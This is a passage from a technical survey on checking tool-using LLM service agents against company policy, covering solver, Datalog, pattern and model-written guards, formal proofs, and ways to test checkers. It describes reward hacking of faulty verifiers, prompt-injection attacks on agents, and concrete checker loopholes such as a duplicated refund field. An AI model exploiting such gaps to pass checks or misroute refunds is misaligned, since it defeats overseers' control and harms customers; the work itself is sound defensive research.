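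### Constraints for a solver

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) wrote the airline policy as logical constraints and checked each call with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver takes a set of conditions on numbers, categories and true-or-false variables, and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

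When the agent proposes a call, a language model reads the conversation and the call's arguments and fills in the variables the rule needs, such as the booking time. The program adds these values to the policy, along with the assertion that the call is permitted. If the solver finds a consistent assignment, the call runs. Otherwise, the program blocks the call and sends the agent a minimal set of conflicting conditions to explain why. The agent gets up to three attempts to revise its plan.

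An early version of their encoding, which came from an automated tool, contained an instructive mistake. In simplified form, its cancellation rule was

```
within_24h ⇒ may_cancel
```

or "if the customer booked within 24 hours, the agent may cancel". Take the $640 reservation, booked 77 hours earlier. Here `within_24h` is false, so the rule puts no restriction on `may_cancel`. The solver is free to set it to true, finds no contradiction, and allows the call. People reading the policy assume that whatever it doesn't permit is forbidden, but in logic someone has to write that down. The correct version uses "exactly when" (⇔) in place of "if":

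```
may_cancel ⇔ ¬flown ∧ (business ∨ within_24h ∨ airline_cancelled
                        ∨ (insured ∧ covered_reason))
```

Even this version can fail if a fact is missing. If the language model doesn't supply a value for `flown`, the solver may set it to "false" and allow the cancellation. A stricter design rejects the call if any assignment consistent with the known facts would break the rule.

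A solver is the strongest of these tools for proofs. Before the checker goes into use, a programmer can use the solver to test whether any reservation with a flown segment satisfies `may_cancel`. For conditions this simple, the solver either returns an example or proves that none exists. The proof covers only the rule, however, so the solver can still give a wrong result if the language model misreads the booking date. Code that reads the date directly from the database avoids this error, and the same applies to any other fact stored there.

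The checks take a lot of work to maintain. Winston and colleagues had to define missing variables, convert timestamps and run the benchmark to find rules that were too loose. They concluded that a person has to review the encoding for completeness. A company would need someone who can read formal logic each time the policy changes.

They tested the solver on the 50 airline tasks with four runs each, using GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. About half of the agent's state-changing calls were invalid without the solver, compared with 29% with it. However, the agent also made fewer correct changes with the solver. Overall success rose only slightly, but it fell less between pass^1 and pass^4, which requires all four runs of a task to succeed. The drop was 26% with the solver and 40% without it.

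### Datalog over a record of events

Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a logic language that grew out of database queries. Their system, FORGE (PCAS in an earlier version), records every message, tool call and tool result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before a call runs, FORGE turns this record into facts and works out what follows from them. In a shortened notation, the cancellation rules look like this:

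```
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), not Retrieved(r).
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), Retrieved(r), not CancellationAllowedFor(r).
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), HasFlownFlight(r).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", so the first line denies a call that cancels a reservation the agent has not retrieved. The order of the lines makes no difference. A denial overrides any permission, which lets a programmer add an exception such as the flown-segment rule without editing the other rules.

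Datalog treats a fact it can't derive as false, so the third rule has the same gap as any prohibition. The first rule closes this gap by requiring a lookup, as long as the lookup returns the flight's status.

Datalog can also follow links over any number of steps, which is awkward to express in a fixed list of conditions. Palumbo and colleagues used this feature in a medical system with five cooperating agents, where an agent had to get approval before querying a drug database. Agents without the approval check made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs, and adding the check blocked them all. Following links is less useful for a service desk with one agent and one customer, and none of the three cancellation rules needs it.

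Evaluating the rules always finishes with a single answer, in time that grows polynomially with the number of facts. Software can also check the rules in advance for contradictions and redundancy, though not exhaustively when rules refer to themselves. FORGE also guarantees that a denied call never runs, provided that every relevant call passes through it and the recorded facts are accurate. It doesn't guarantee that the rules match the company's document or, when a rule calls a language model to interpret text, that the model interprets it correctly.

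Each desk needed several dozen rules, plus helper code to recognise things like a request for a checked bag, and all of it has to be updated when the policy or the tools change. The rules run quickly, with a median decision time of less than a millisecond.

Three models attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks, four times each with the gate and four times without, for 1,968 conversations in each condition. With the gate, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline desk and from 86.3% to 87.4% at the shop, whose tools already enforce many of the rules. On the airline desk, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE denied 93 airline calls, including 42 cancellations and 22 additions of bags that the customer had not requested.

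GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points with FORGE and 10.4 points with the four Python gates of Reddy and colleagues, on the same desk and from a similar starting level. The larger gain doesn't show that Datalog is a better language than Python, because FORGE also had many more rules, the two experiments used different models to play the customer, and Palumbo and colleagues changed the customer's instructions to stop conversations from ending too early.

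### Patterns over sequences of calls

Rules about the order of calls matter even when the outcome is right. Palumbo and colleagues audited the shop conversations that ran without a gate and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before identifying the customer. The benchmark still gave 13 of these full marks.

Sapien expresses order directly. Its rules are regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, but they match tool calls in place of letters. A dot means "then", `+` means "or", `*` means "any number of times", and `||` lets two procedures interleave. A rule for a return could look like this:

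```
get_order_details@o .
return_delivered_order_items(payment_method_id=PREDICATE(ok_destination))
```

`@o` stores the result of the lookup, and the Python function `ok_destination` compares the refund's destination with the payment record in `o`. The agent can't make the return before the lookup.

A pattern lists what the agent may do and forbids everything else. As written, this pattern would reject the two calls the agent made to identify Mei Davis and read her profile, so the programmer has to add every harmless lookup wherever it might occur. Tiffany and colleagues compile each pattern into a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them, and track which states the agent could be in. Interleaving procedures multiplies their states, so two procedures with three states each need nine, and six need 729.

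Software could analyse such patterns in advance if they used simple equality tests instead of Python functions. Tiffany and colleagues gave up advance analysis for flexibility, and evaluate the functions only when a call arrives. Hand-picked values can also be fragile. One function checked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury", so a legitimate task failed.

They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the patterns still allowed the attack. On AgentDojo the patterns ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks than without a policy. This is weak evidence for a service desk, because a language model wrote a new pattern for each task from the user's request. Sapien is meant to keep an agent to what its user wants, but a service agent often has to refuse what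 the customer wants, and a pattern derived from "cancel my flight" would permit the cancellation. The company would have to write the patterns from its own policy. They would suit fixed procedures, such as identifying the customer before opening an order, better than the cancellation rule, which depends mostly on the reservation and hardly at all on the sequence of calls.

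## Having a language model write the checks

An engineer has to update handwritten checks whenever the policy or the tools change, so several groups have used a language model for this work instead. The model can write the checking code, or it can choose predicates from a set written by an engineer and attach them to tools.

### Writing code until the tests pass

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues had a model write the code. Their pipeline produces ToolGuards, Python functions that run just before a tool call and can stop it. Kang and colleagues later tested the same system on the airline desk.

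The first stage maps the policy to the tools. For each tool, the model works through these steps:

1. It lists the rules that apply to the tool and copies the supporting sentences from the policy.
2. It looks again for rules it missed.
3. It splits compound rules and merges duplicates.
4. It sets aside any rule that a guard couldn't check from the call's arguments, the conversation or other tools.
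5. It writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that violate it.

A person can then correct the result, using a screen that shows which policy sentences the model has not linked to a tool. For `cancel_reservation`, the airline policy gives rules about the 24-hour window, insurance and the customer's confirmation. In one compliant example, a customer cancels an insured basic-economy flight for a reason the insurance covers.

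The second stage produces the code. Ordinary software generates over 800 lines of data types and empty functions from the tool descriptions. The model turns each example into a test and makes up the database replies that the test needs. For example, to test a booking for three passengers on a flight with too few seats, it has the flight lookup return two economy seats. The model then writes one function per rule. A type checker and the tests check each function for errors, and the model rewrites the function until every test passes or the model runs out of attempts.

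The tests come from the model's own reading of the policy, so they can't reveal a misreading. If the mapping leaves out the flown-segment rule, no test covers that rule, and a guard that omits it still passes. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore wrote 61 tests by hand and used them only for scoring. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of these tests when people had done the mapping and 75% when GPT-4o had done it. Guards written by GPT-4o passed an average of 31%. Newer models would probably do better, but their guards could still pass all their own tests and fail independent ones.

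The mapping was also incomplete. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that people had linked to the tools, and its mapping got worse when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. The researchers consider missed passages more serious than extra ones, because a reviewer can delete a wrong entry more easily than notice a missing one.

Splitting the rules also risks blocking calls that the policy allows. The model splits rules at "or", but a tool's guard allows a call only if every rule function succeeds. Suppose one function requires that the customer booked within the last 24 hours or that the airline cancelled the flight, and another requires insurance. A sick customer with insurance who booked three days ago would pass the second function but fail the first, although the policy lets her cancel. Each generated test covers one rule in isolation, so all the tests could pass despite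 this error.

The original live test couldn't have exposed this problem, because it used only the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. On those tasks, the guards raised success from 45.0% to 68.5%. When Kang and colleagues included tasks that required a change, the guards roughly halved success on them.

### Choosing from prepared predicates

NOMOS, the compiler built by Yu and colleagues, restricts the model much more. People prepare a vocabulary of 34 predicates for the three service desks, with code to evaluate each one. They also fill in two tables. The first lists the tools that can satisfy or clear each predicate's condition, and the second lists the arguments that the predicate reads. The compiler then makes four passes:

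1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model reads each clause, completes the phrase "block when" with a condition from the vocabulary, and names the tools to guard. It does this five times, because its answers vary between runs.
3. Ordinary code checks every candidate rule against the tool definitions and the two tables, and repairs or rejects the broken ones. A majority vote over the five runs then decides which combinations of predicate and tool to keep.
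4. Ordinary code writes the surviving rules to a file, each with the policy sentence it came from, and records every repair and rejection.

In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely and sometimes inverted them, blocking the permitted case. That error disappeared once the model could specify only when to block and the compiler determined whether the rule was a prohibition or a precondition.

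The model outputs data that the gate's existing code interprets, so people still write the hardest part. For the airline's cancellation clause, the model picks the predicate `cancellation_ineligible`, which already contains the logic for the four grounds, and attaches it to `cancel_reservation`.

### One clause from sentence to rule

The shop's policy says that the agent must authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, by finding her user ID from her email address or from her name and ZIP code. The model turned this into a candidate that amounts to:

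```
block when:  user_has_not_been_authenticated
tools:       all
```

A person would understand what this means, but a gate would apply it literally. It would block `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip` until the agent had authenticated the customer, which the agent can do only by calling one of those two functions.

The third pass finds the problem without consulting the policy again. It first confirms that the condition is in the vocabulary. The first table then gives the two lookups as the tools that can clear the condition, and both exist at the shop. (The airline desk has no authentication tool, so there the compiler rejects the same rule as impossible to satisfy.) The condition doesn't depend on any argument of the call, so it can apply to any tool. Finally, the pass removes from the guarded tools those that would clear the condition:

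guarded tools = proposed tools \ tools that clear the condition

The repaired rule applies to ten tools: the seven that change data and the three that look up orders, products and customer profiles. The agent can now authenticate the customer and then continue. The compiler logs the two tools it removed from the rule, with the reason "tool satisfies the condition it would be blocked by".

This repair preserves the clause's meaning, but some repairs change it. In the messaging part of AgentDojo, a prohibition on unknown recipients never fired because the tools had no `recipient` argument. The compiler substituted a broader predicate that covers any target the user didn't name. The 15 attacks that had succeeded now failed, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Somebody should review this kind of repair before using the rule, especially as a reward.

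The compiler also checks for deadlocks one rule at a time. If two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other, both pass the check, but the agent can call neither tool. Yu and colleagues confirmed this with a two-rule file.

### How often the extracted rules were broken

The table counts the candidates with a structural defect, meaning that the rule named real tools but could not work as written.

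| Defect | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| A consent rule covers lookups as well as changes | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool on this desk can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

After repairs, rejections, merging duplicates and the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. None of the candidate rules named a tool that doesn't exist, so a simple search for invented names would have found nothing.

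The 79 airline candidates come from five runs over the same policy, so one mistake can count up to five times. For example, five candidates attached the insurance condition to the tool for changing flights. The totals show how often the model made structural mistakes, and the number of distinct mistakes is smaller. The vote removes a candidate that appears in only one or two runs, but it keeps a mistake that the model makes in every run. It discarded only three airline candidates and one shop candidate.

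Yu and colleagues took a fresh set of candidates and switched off the checks to see which defects would reach the gate. Without checks or voting, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 shop rules could not function. One of the three broken shop rules was the authentication rule that blocks every conversation. With voting and every check except the test for missing arguments, 3 of 10 airline rules still could not function.

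With every check on, no unusable rules remained. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers counted a rule as unusable if it deadlocked, could never be satisfied or read a missing argument, and the compiler tests for the same three faults. A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong, as the rule that blocks cabin changes in basic economy did. To look for such errors, the researchers replay the rules over recorded conversations.

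### A larger model and a hand-written set

The model in these experiments has 26 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own hardware. The researchers repeated the extraction with a frontier model, which cost $1.02, and found two of the same kinds of defect. Six of the frontier model's 91 candidate rules read an argument that the tool doesn't have. A seventh error got into the finished rule file. It was a rule that required authentication for all 14 airline tools, although the airline desk had no way to authenticate. The rule would have refused every call, but the gate, which repeats most of the checks when it loads a file, removed it.

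They then ran the airline tasks with each rule set in the same gate, and also with a hand-written set.

| Rules | Number enforced | pass^1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Extracted by the small model | 10 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Extracted by the frontier model | 14 | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| Written by hand | 16 | 42.8% | 28.0% |

Among the three rule sets, only the small model's lead over the hand-written set at pass^1 is hard to explain by chance. With 50 tasks, the experiment could have missed a real difference of about five percentage points, so it doesn't show that the three sets are equally good.

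Task success is also an indirect measure of how faithfully the rules follow the policy. Omitting a clause that the tasks never test doesn't lower a rule set's task success. Two rule sets can also share an error. For example, the hand-written rules and the small model's rules both wrongly block cabin changes in basic economy. Yu and colleagues published the rules but not the compiler or the predicates' code, so outsiders can check which predicate guards which tool but not how the gate evaluates each predicate.

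### Cedar policies with a generator and critics

Structural checks on a rule file are easy to run, but they test little beyond whether the rules can work. Writing the rules in a formal policy language allows further checks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar, Amazon's access-control language. Ordinary code derives a schema from the tool definitions, and a language model writes policies that must fit it. Cedar's own tools then check for syntax errors, mismatches with the schema, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. A second language model judges whether the policies match the original text. The first model receives both sets of comments and tries again.

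The first group of checks gives a definite answer, but the second model has to judge whether a policy means the same as the document. Cedar also keeps no memory of earlier calls. A service desk needs many rules about the order of actions, which Mondl and colleagues leave to future work.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on recorded runs of agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had written an 88-rule policy for these agents and coded 23 of the rules by hand. In 300 ordinary runs with the hand-coded rules in place, those rules recorded no remaining violations, while the Cedar policies blocked something in 167 runs. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to broader coverage of the policy. But the Cedar policies blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, only one fewer than a ban on all writing would have blocked, and the researchers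 didn't measure how many of the blocks were correct.

Amazon Web Services also documents this approach in a guide to writing policies in natural language for AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Mondl and colleagues cite the guide.

In their pipeline, the judgement about meaning happens while the model is still revising the policy, but *AutoCedar* (2026) moves it to the start. The system first uses material that people have reviewed to work out what the policy must allow and forbid, and links each condition to its source sentences. A model then writes the policy, and the system returns every failure to it, with a counterexample where there is one. The model can change the policy to fix these failures, but it can't change the conditions the policy must meet.

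When given the target, this method met it on all 221 tasks of a benchmark. In a separate test of 200 cases, *AutoCedar* compared the resulting policy with a correct one and found them equivalent in 89.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The two tests used different cases, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that meeting a formal target is now easier than getting the target right.

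### Training the model that writes the rules

Repairing a policy takes several model calls and a formal target each time. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, instead train a small model to write a correct Cedar policy in one attempt. They work on access control, and one of their examples shows how an exception can go wrong. A finance manager can make payments in business hours only. The invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. A model might write two permissions, one for each case:

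(business hours ∧ approved) ∨ corporate network

This lets a manager on the corporate network issue payments at midnight. The exception should lift only the approval requirement:

business hours ∧ (approved ∨ corporate network)

To detect such errors, they judge each policy against a plan made by AutoCedar. Let P be the set of requests that the policy allows, R the set that a reference policy allows, and D the requests that a particular check concerns. There are three kinds of check:

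- A ceiling check requires P ∩ D ⊆ R, so the policy allows nothing beyond the reference.
- A floor check requires R ∩ D ⊆ P, so it allows everything in the reference.
- A liveness check requires P ∩ R ∩ D to contain at least one request, so the task remains possible.

The midnight payment fails a ceiling check, and a solver can return that request as a counterexample. A service-desk checker also needs both a ceiling, to catch requests it wrongly accepts, and a floor, to catch requests it wrongly rejects.

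Frontier models nearly always wrote valid Cedar, but most of their policies had at least one error. With one attempt per scenario and no feedback, GPT-6 Astra satisfied the whole plan in 33.6% of 375 test scenarios and Claude Opus 5 in 30.7%. Opus 5 still passed almost three quarters of the individual checks. The share of completely correct policies matters more than the share of checks passed, because a mostly correct checker can still contain an error that an agent will find during training.

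Training on verified examples raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 2.7% to 42.9%. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward then added almost nothing. For about a third of the training inputs, every attempt failed, so none scored above the group's average and the model learned nothing from those inputs. The most successful variant showed the model a description of a failed check, with a counterexample if there was one, and let it try again. It then used those attempts to train the model to answer without the hint. This raised the score to 46.9%, a gain of 15 scenarios from a single training run.

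The comparison with frontier models favours the trained model, because the test scenarios come from the same 44 templates as its training data. Even with this advantage, more than half of its policies failed. A policy counts as "correct" here if it satisfies the plan, so if the plan misstates the requirement, a policy with the same error would be rewarded.

### Contracts and proofs

The strongest guarantees come from proofs about the checking code. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a Python function and a contract for it. The contract lists what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards. In the usual notation,

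{C_pre} p {C_post}

means that if C_pre holds and program p runs, C_post will hold at the end. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and then passes it to Nagini, a program that tries to prove that Python code satisfies a contract. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the contract. When no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible reading itself, which on a service desk would mean that software decided questions such as what counts as consent.

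The proof covers every input that satisfies the contract's opening conditions, not just the cases someone thought to test. But a language model supplies the inputs at run time, and if it misreads the booking date, the proven function gives the wrong verdict. Miculicich and colleagues tested the system on hijacking attacks and access control, not on customer service. In their breakdown by component, the generated function and the earlier rounds of checking had reduced successful attacks to zero before they added the proof. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the proof improved security, though a benchmark of this kind may miss the rare inputs for which a proof is most useful.

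*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A frontier model writes a formal specification of the policy, then a checker for each rule, and then a proof that the checker agrees with the specification in every case. People have to review only the specification, which saves work if the specification is shorter and clearer than the code.

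Their checkers can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and a run counts as compliant as long as no rule returns "false". One of their example checks compares the target of a refund with the original payment source. If the agent never looked up how the customer paid, the check returns "unknown" and doesn't count against the run. A proof can't correct this, because the definition of compliance treats missing facts as harmless.

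### What a proof leaves to the reader of the policy

A proof shows that code matches a formal specification. Somebody still has to establish that the specification matches the prose. Suppose the contract for the airline's cancellation check is:

```
may_cancel ⇒ ¬flown
```

A function that refuses every cancellation satisfies it. Adding a second condition rules that function out:

```
(within_24h ∧ ¬flown) ⇒ may_cancel
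```

But a function that allows every cancellation before departure satisfies both conditions, because neither covers fares or insurance. A verifier would correctly accept this function, and the airline would lose money on every uninsured economy booking the agent cancelled. The full "exactly when" rule closes these gaps, but a person has to notice that the shorter contract is incomplete. Miculicich and colleagues say their guarantee depends on the user confirming that the constraints express what the user meant.

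Someone reviewing a specification needs to see each formal condition next to its source sentence, and to see which sentences have no condition. NOMOS and AutoCedar keep each rule linked to its source sentence, and the ToolGuards screen shows unlinked sentences. These aids help less when an exception is elsewhere in the document. For example, a rule that blocks every change to basic-economy flights looks correct beside the airline's sentence about those flights, but another clause permits cabin changes. The reviewer should therefore check each rule against everything the policy says about the tool it governs.

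Revising a specification in response to test results can also move it away from the written policy. Bhat and colleagues tested a telephone support agent that received all the customer's information at the start and held no conversation. The agent's average score was 32.2% without checks and 42.1% with checks derived from the policy. The researchers then added rules based on failed runs, which raised the score to 71.1%. Adding a check in which a small model listed the tool calls each task needed raised it to 87.7%. A version with Lean proofs scored 83.8%, which the researchers describe as competitive with the 87.7% from the Python checks, which people had validated. However, most of the Python version's gain came from information outside the written policy, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either version translated the document.

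One of the added rules requires a top-up of a customer's mobile data to be exactly 2 GB. The written policy allows at most 2 GB, but the benchmark's tasks require exactly that amount. Bhat and colleagues treat this as a gap in the policy, and their stricter rule helps the agent complete the tasks. On a real service desk, the rule would reject a 1 GB top-up that the company allows, and using it as a reward would train the agent never to offer one.

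## Testing a checker before relying on it

A policy checker can run without errors, pass its own tests and even satisfy a proof, and still give wrong verdicts. Every kind of test misses some mistakes, so a team needs several kinds before relying on a checker, starting with those that take the least effort.

### Good and bad calls for each clause

The simplest test is a list of calls whose correct verdicts a person has worked out from the policy. Each clause needs at least one call that it allows and one that it forbids, and a clause with alternatives or exceptions needs more. For the airline's cancellation rule, a sensible list would contain:

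- four allowed cancellations, each resting on only one of the four grounds
- the same four with a flown segment, which makes them forbidden
- a cancellation with no ground at all
- a cancellation by an insured customer whose reason the insurance doesn't cover, and one by a sick customer without insurance
- two cancellations just inside and just outside the 24-hour limit

The four allowed cases would expose the splitting error that can occur in Zwerdling and colleagues' pipeline, where one function requires a recent booking and another requires insurance, even though either should be enough. A test customer who booked an hour ago and also has insurance would pass both functions, so that test would not reveal the error.

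### How often model-written verifiers are wrong

Allowed calls need at least as much attention as forbidden ones, because language models that write verifiers go wrong mostly by rejecting good work. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks, including τ²-bench. For each task, the model received the same instructions and environment as an agent that had to solve it. It then wrote a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any attempted solution. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 cases that the models had not seen:

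- 222 reference solutions, one for each task
- 1,344 valid variants, which change the presentation or reach a correct result by another route
- 2,629 ordinary errors, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value
- 798 attacks, most of which exploit a gap in the checking or fake a sign of success

Each model's score is the percentage of valid solutions its verifiers accepted plus the percentage of invalid solutions they rejected, minus 100. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. When all the models used the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 62, and the weakest model scored 10.6. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. All 19 models had this imbalance. The highest score with any agent software was 66.2, achieved by Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and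 those verifiers accepted only 75.8% of valid solutions.

The averages over the 19 models differ a lot by type of task:

| What the verifier examines | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions and the resulting state | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to program code | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The τ²-bench tasks belong to the middle row. These verifiers judge whether an agent completed a whole task, which is a different and probably harder job than deciding whether one call broke one clause. The percentages therefore suggest that policy checkers may also make mistakes, but they don't show how often.

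Resistance to attacks can also be misleading. On the tasks in the middle row, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. For the nine models whose false rejects Yin and colleagues could trace, between 88% and 96% came from verifiers that rejected every case for their task, good or bad. Testing with one known-good case per task would have exposed all of those verifiers.

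### Why the models' own tests missed the errors

The models could test their verifiers before submitting them. To find out why this didn't help, Yin and colleagues read the code and logs of 16 faulty verifiers by GPT-6 Astra. In eight of them, the self-tests used only solutions that the verifier's mistaken condition happened to allow. In the other eight, no valid solution passed a complete self-test, and the model submitted the verifier anyway but reported that its testing was incomplete. The researchers chose these 16 to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

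One of the eight untested verifiers was for a shop task involving an order with three office items. It recognised office items from a list of words that lacked "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Another, for a bank's service desk, also rejected all nine valid solutions, because each used a harmless lookup that was missing from the verifier's list of permitted tools.

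Passing self-tests can be weak evidence that a verifier works. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two verifiers for a task about cancelling restaurant bookings, using different agent software for each. One passed its self-tests, which supplied the calls only in structured form. The hidden cases also included the original text of each call. The verifier required that text to be valid JSON, a common data format, although the task didn't, and it rejected all seven valid solutions. The other verifier never completed a self-test because of a technical fault, but it accepted all seven.

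The models could also run the task's environment only 20 times, for exploration and testing combined. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort and with the common software, used all 20 runs before it first wrote the verifier. Its overall score was almost the same as at low effort.

Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a verifier to the task's requirements, then testing the verifier with solutions that differ in ways the requirements allow. They did not test whether this helps. For a policy checker, someone who hasn't seen the code would use the policy to write the test calls that the checker should accept.

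### Altering a correct transcript

Invented calls test clauses under tidy conditions, while real conversations contain extra lookups, repeated questions and changes of plan. A tester can start from a transcript that a person has confirmed as compliant, change a detail, and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Suppose the San Francisco customer has no insurance and agrees to cancel her basic-economy reservation 21 hours after booking it. The checker should then give these verdicts on the cancellation:

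| Change to the transcript or database | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent first looks up an unrelated flight | allowed |
| The customer says "yes, please" instead of "yes" | allowed |
| The customer says "yes" only after the call | forbidden |
| One flight has already landed | forbidden |
| The booking is four hours older | forbidden |
| The booking is four hours older but in business class | allowed |
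| The booking is four hours older, and the agent claims that the airline cancelled the flight | forbidden |

The last row tests whether the checker takes facts from the agent's own claims.

The same method works for verifiers that compare an agent's actions with a reference answer. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks. This verifier allows the agent to look up anything and complete independent goals in any order. The agent's state-changing actions must use the same tools as the reference, the same number of times, and an action that depends on another must come after it. The verifier compares identifiers exactly and uses a language model to compare free text.

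Each of these rules suggests a way to test the checker by altering the reference actions. The verdict should stay the same if a tester adds a lookup, swaps two independent actions or rewords a message without changing its meaning. It should change if the tester removes an action, changes an identifier or moves an action ahead of one it depends on.

Froger and colleagues also compared their verifier with human labels on 450 recorded attempts. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, while a language model judging alone agreed with 72%. Of the attempts the verifier passed, 99% were correct, compared with only 53% of those the model passed. These figures don't show how the verifier performs once an agent trains against it and can learn to exploit its gaps.

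A tester can also alter the checker to see whether the tests are thorough enough, a method called mutation testing. If someone deletes the flown-segment condition from `may_cancel` and every test still gives the same verdict, no test covers that condition. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such alterations to the human-written verifiers that served as their standard, and kept a task only if its test cases exposed every alteration to its verifier. The cases also had to expose three useless verifiers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.

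### Fuzzing

Fuzzing a checker means automatically generating many unusual or faulty inputs and looking for wrong verdicts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to programs that compute training rewards for mathematical answers, tool calls and code. For each kind of task, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one, ran both on the same inputs, and looked for inputs that only the faulty one accepted.

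The tool-call inputs included wrong tool names, wrong values, unexpected fields and calls buried in other text. The faulty verifier checked only whether the required fields were present. In ten runs with 500 incorrect calls each, it accepted 87% on average, while the strict one accepted none. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time:

| Check added | Incorrect calls still accepted, out of 500 |
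|---|---|
| Required fields present | 437 |
| Correct tool name | 374 |
| Correct argument values | 187 |
| No unexpected fields | 124 |
| No repeated fields | 62 |
| Nothing in the output except the call | 0 |

Repeated fields could let through a forbidden refund. A tool call might contain `payment_method_id` twice, once with the original card and once with a different one. If the checker reads the original card but the tool uses the other, the checker will approve the call and the tool will send the refund to the wrong card.

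Because Ray planted the bugs, the results measure what fuzzing can find, not how common such bugs are. The tool-call inputs were all incorrect, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. When Ray tested `jsonschema`, an open-source data validation library, it accepted none of 80 faulty calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A fuzzing run should therefore include valid inputs and count parsing failures separately from rejections.

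Exploitable gaps in a checker can be easy to find without seeing its code. In 98 of 100 trials, a search whose only feedback was the reward from the faulty tool-call verifier needed at most two attempts to find a call that the verifier wrongly accepted. A fixed pool of templates made the search easier, but an agent in training makes far more than two attempts.

At a service desk, unusual combinations of facts are probably a bigger risk than malformed calls. To test for them, a program could generate thousands of reservations with random fares, booking times and flight statuses. Nobody would need to work out the correct verdict for each one, because some properties must hold for all of them. For example, the checker must never allow a cancellation after a flight has departed, and making a booking more recent must never turn an allowed cancellation into a forbidden one.

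### Replaying recorded conversations

Generated tests still depend on what their author thought to vary. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, measured this effect in evaluators that a model wrote for 30 file-management tasks. The evaluators agreed with the benchmark's verifier on all 141 test states from the generation process, but on only 113 of the 122 states that agents later produced, wrongly accepting three and wrongly rejecting six. Li and colleagues corrected the false accepts by building new pairs of tests that differed only in whether the state contained the flaw.

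A company that already runs a service agent can test a checker on its recorded conversations. Yu and colleagues replay their compiled rules over conversations from an agent that had no gate. For each binding, meaning one rule attached to one tool, they count how many calls the rule would have refused in conversations where the agent solved the task. They flag the binding for repair if it would have refused at least 90% of those calls.

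This test caught an inverted rule in telephone support. The policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into:

```
block when:  overdue_bill_outstanding
tool:        send_payment_request
```

This rule blocks payment requests in the only situation where the policy permits them. It had passed every structural check because its predicate existed and could work with the tool. In the replay, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in solved conversations (95.9%). The same predicate also guarded `resume_line`, the tool that reactivates a customer's phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The fix was to remove the binding to payment requests and keep the one to `resume_line`, because deleting the whole rule would also have removed a useful check.

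No airline or shop binding reached the 90% line. The airline's consent rule came closest, refusing five of the six bookings made in solved conversations. Most refusals of this kind came from the per-change reading of consent. A binding can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, the faulty basic-economy binding stayed below the line even though it refuses permitted cabin changes.

A solved task doesn't prove that every call in it complied, so some refusals in these conversations are correct. The replay also continues with the recorded conversation after a refusal, whereas a live agent would respond to the refusal. The test detects only false rejects, so a rule that never fires passes. Five of the 16 airline bindings and 12 of the 24 shop bindings blocked nothing in the recorded conversations. Either the agent never broke those rules or the bindings don't work. Running a known bad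 call through each binding would show which.

### Asking a model for a second opinion

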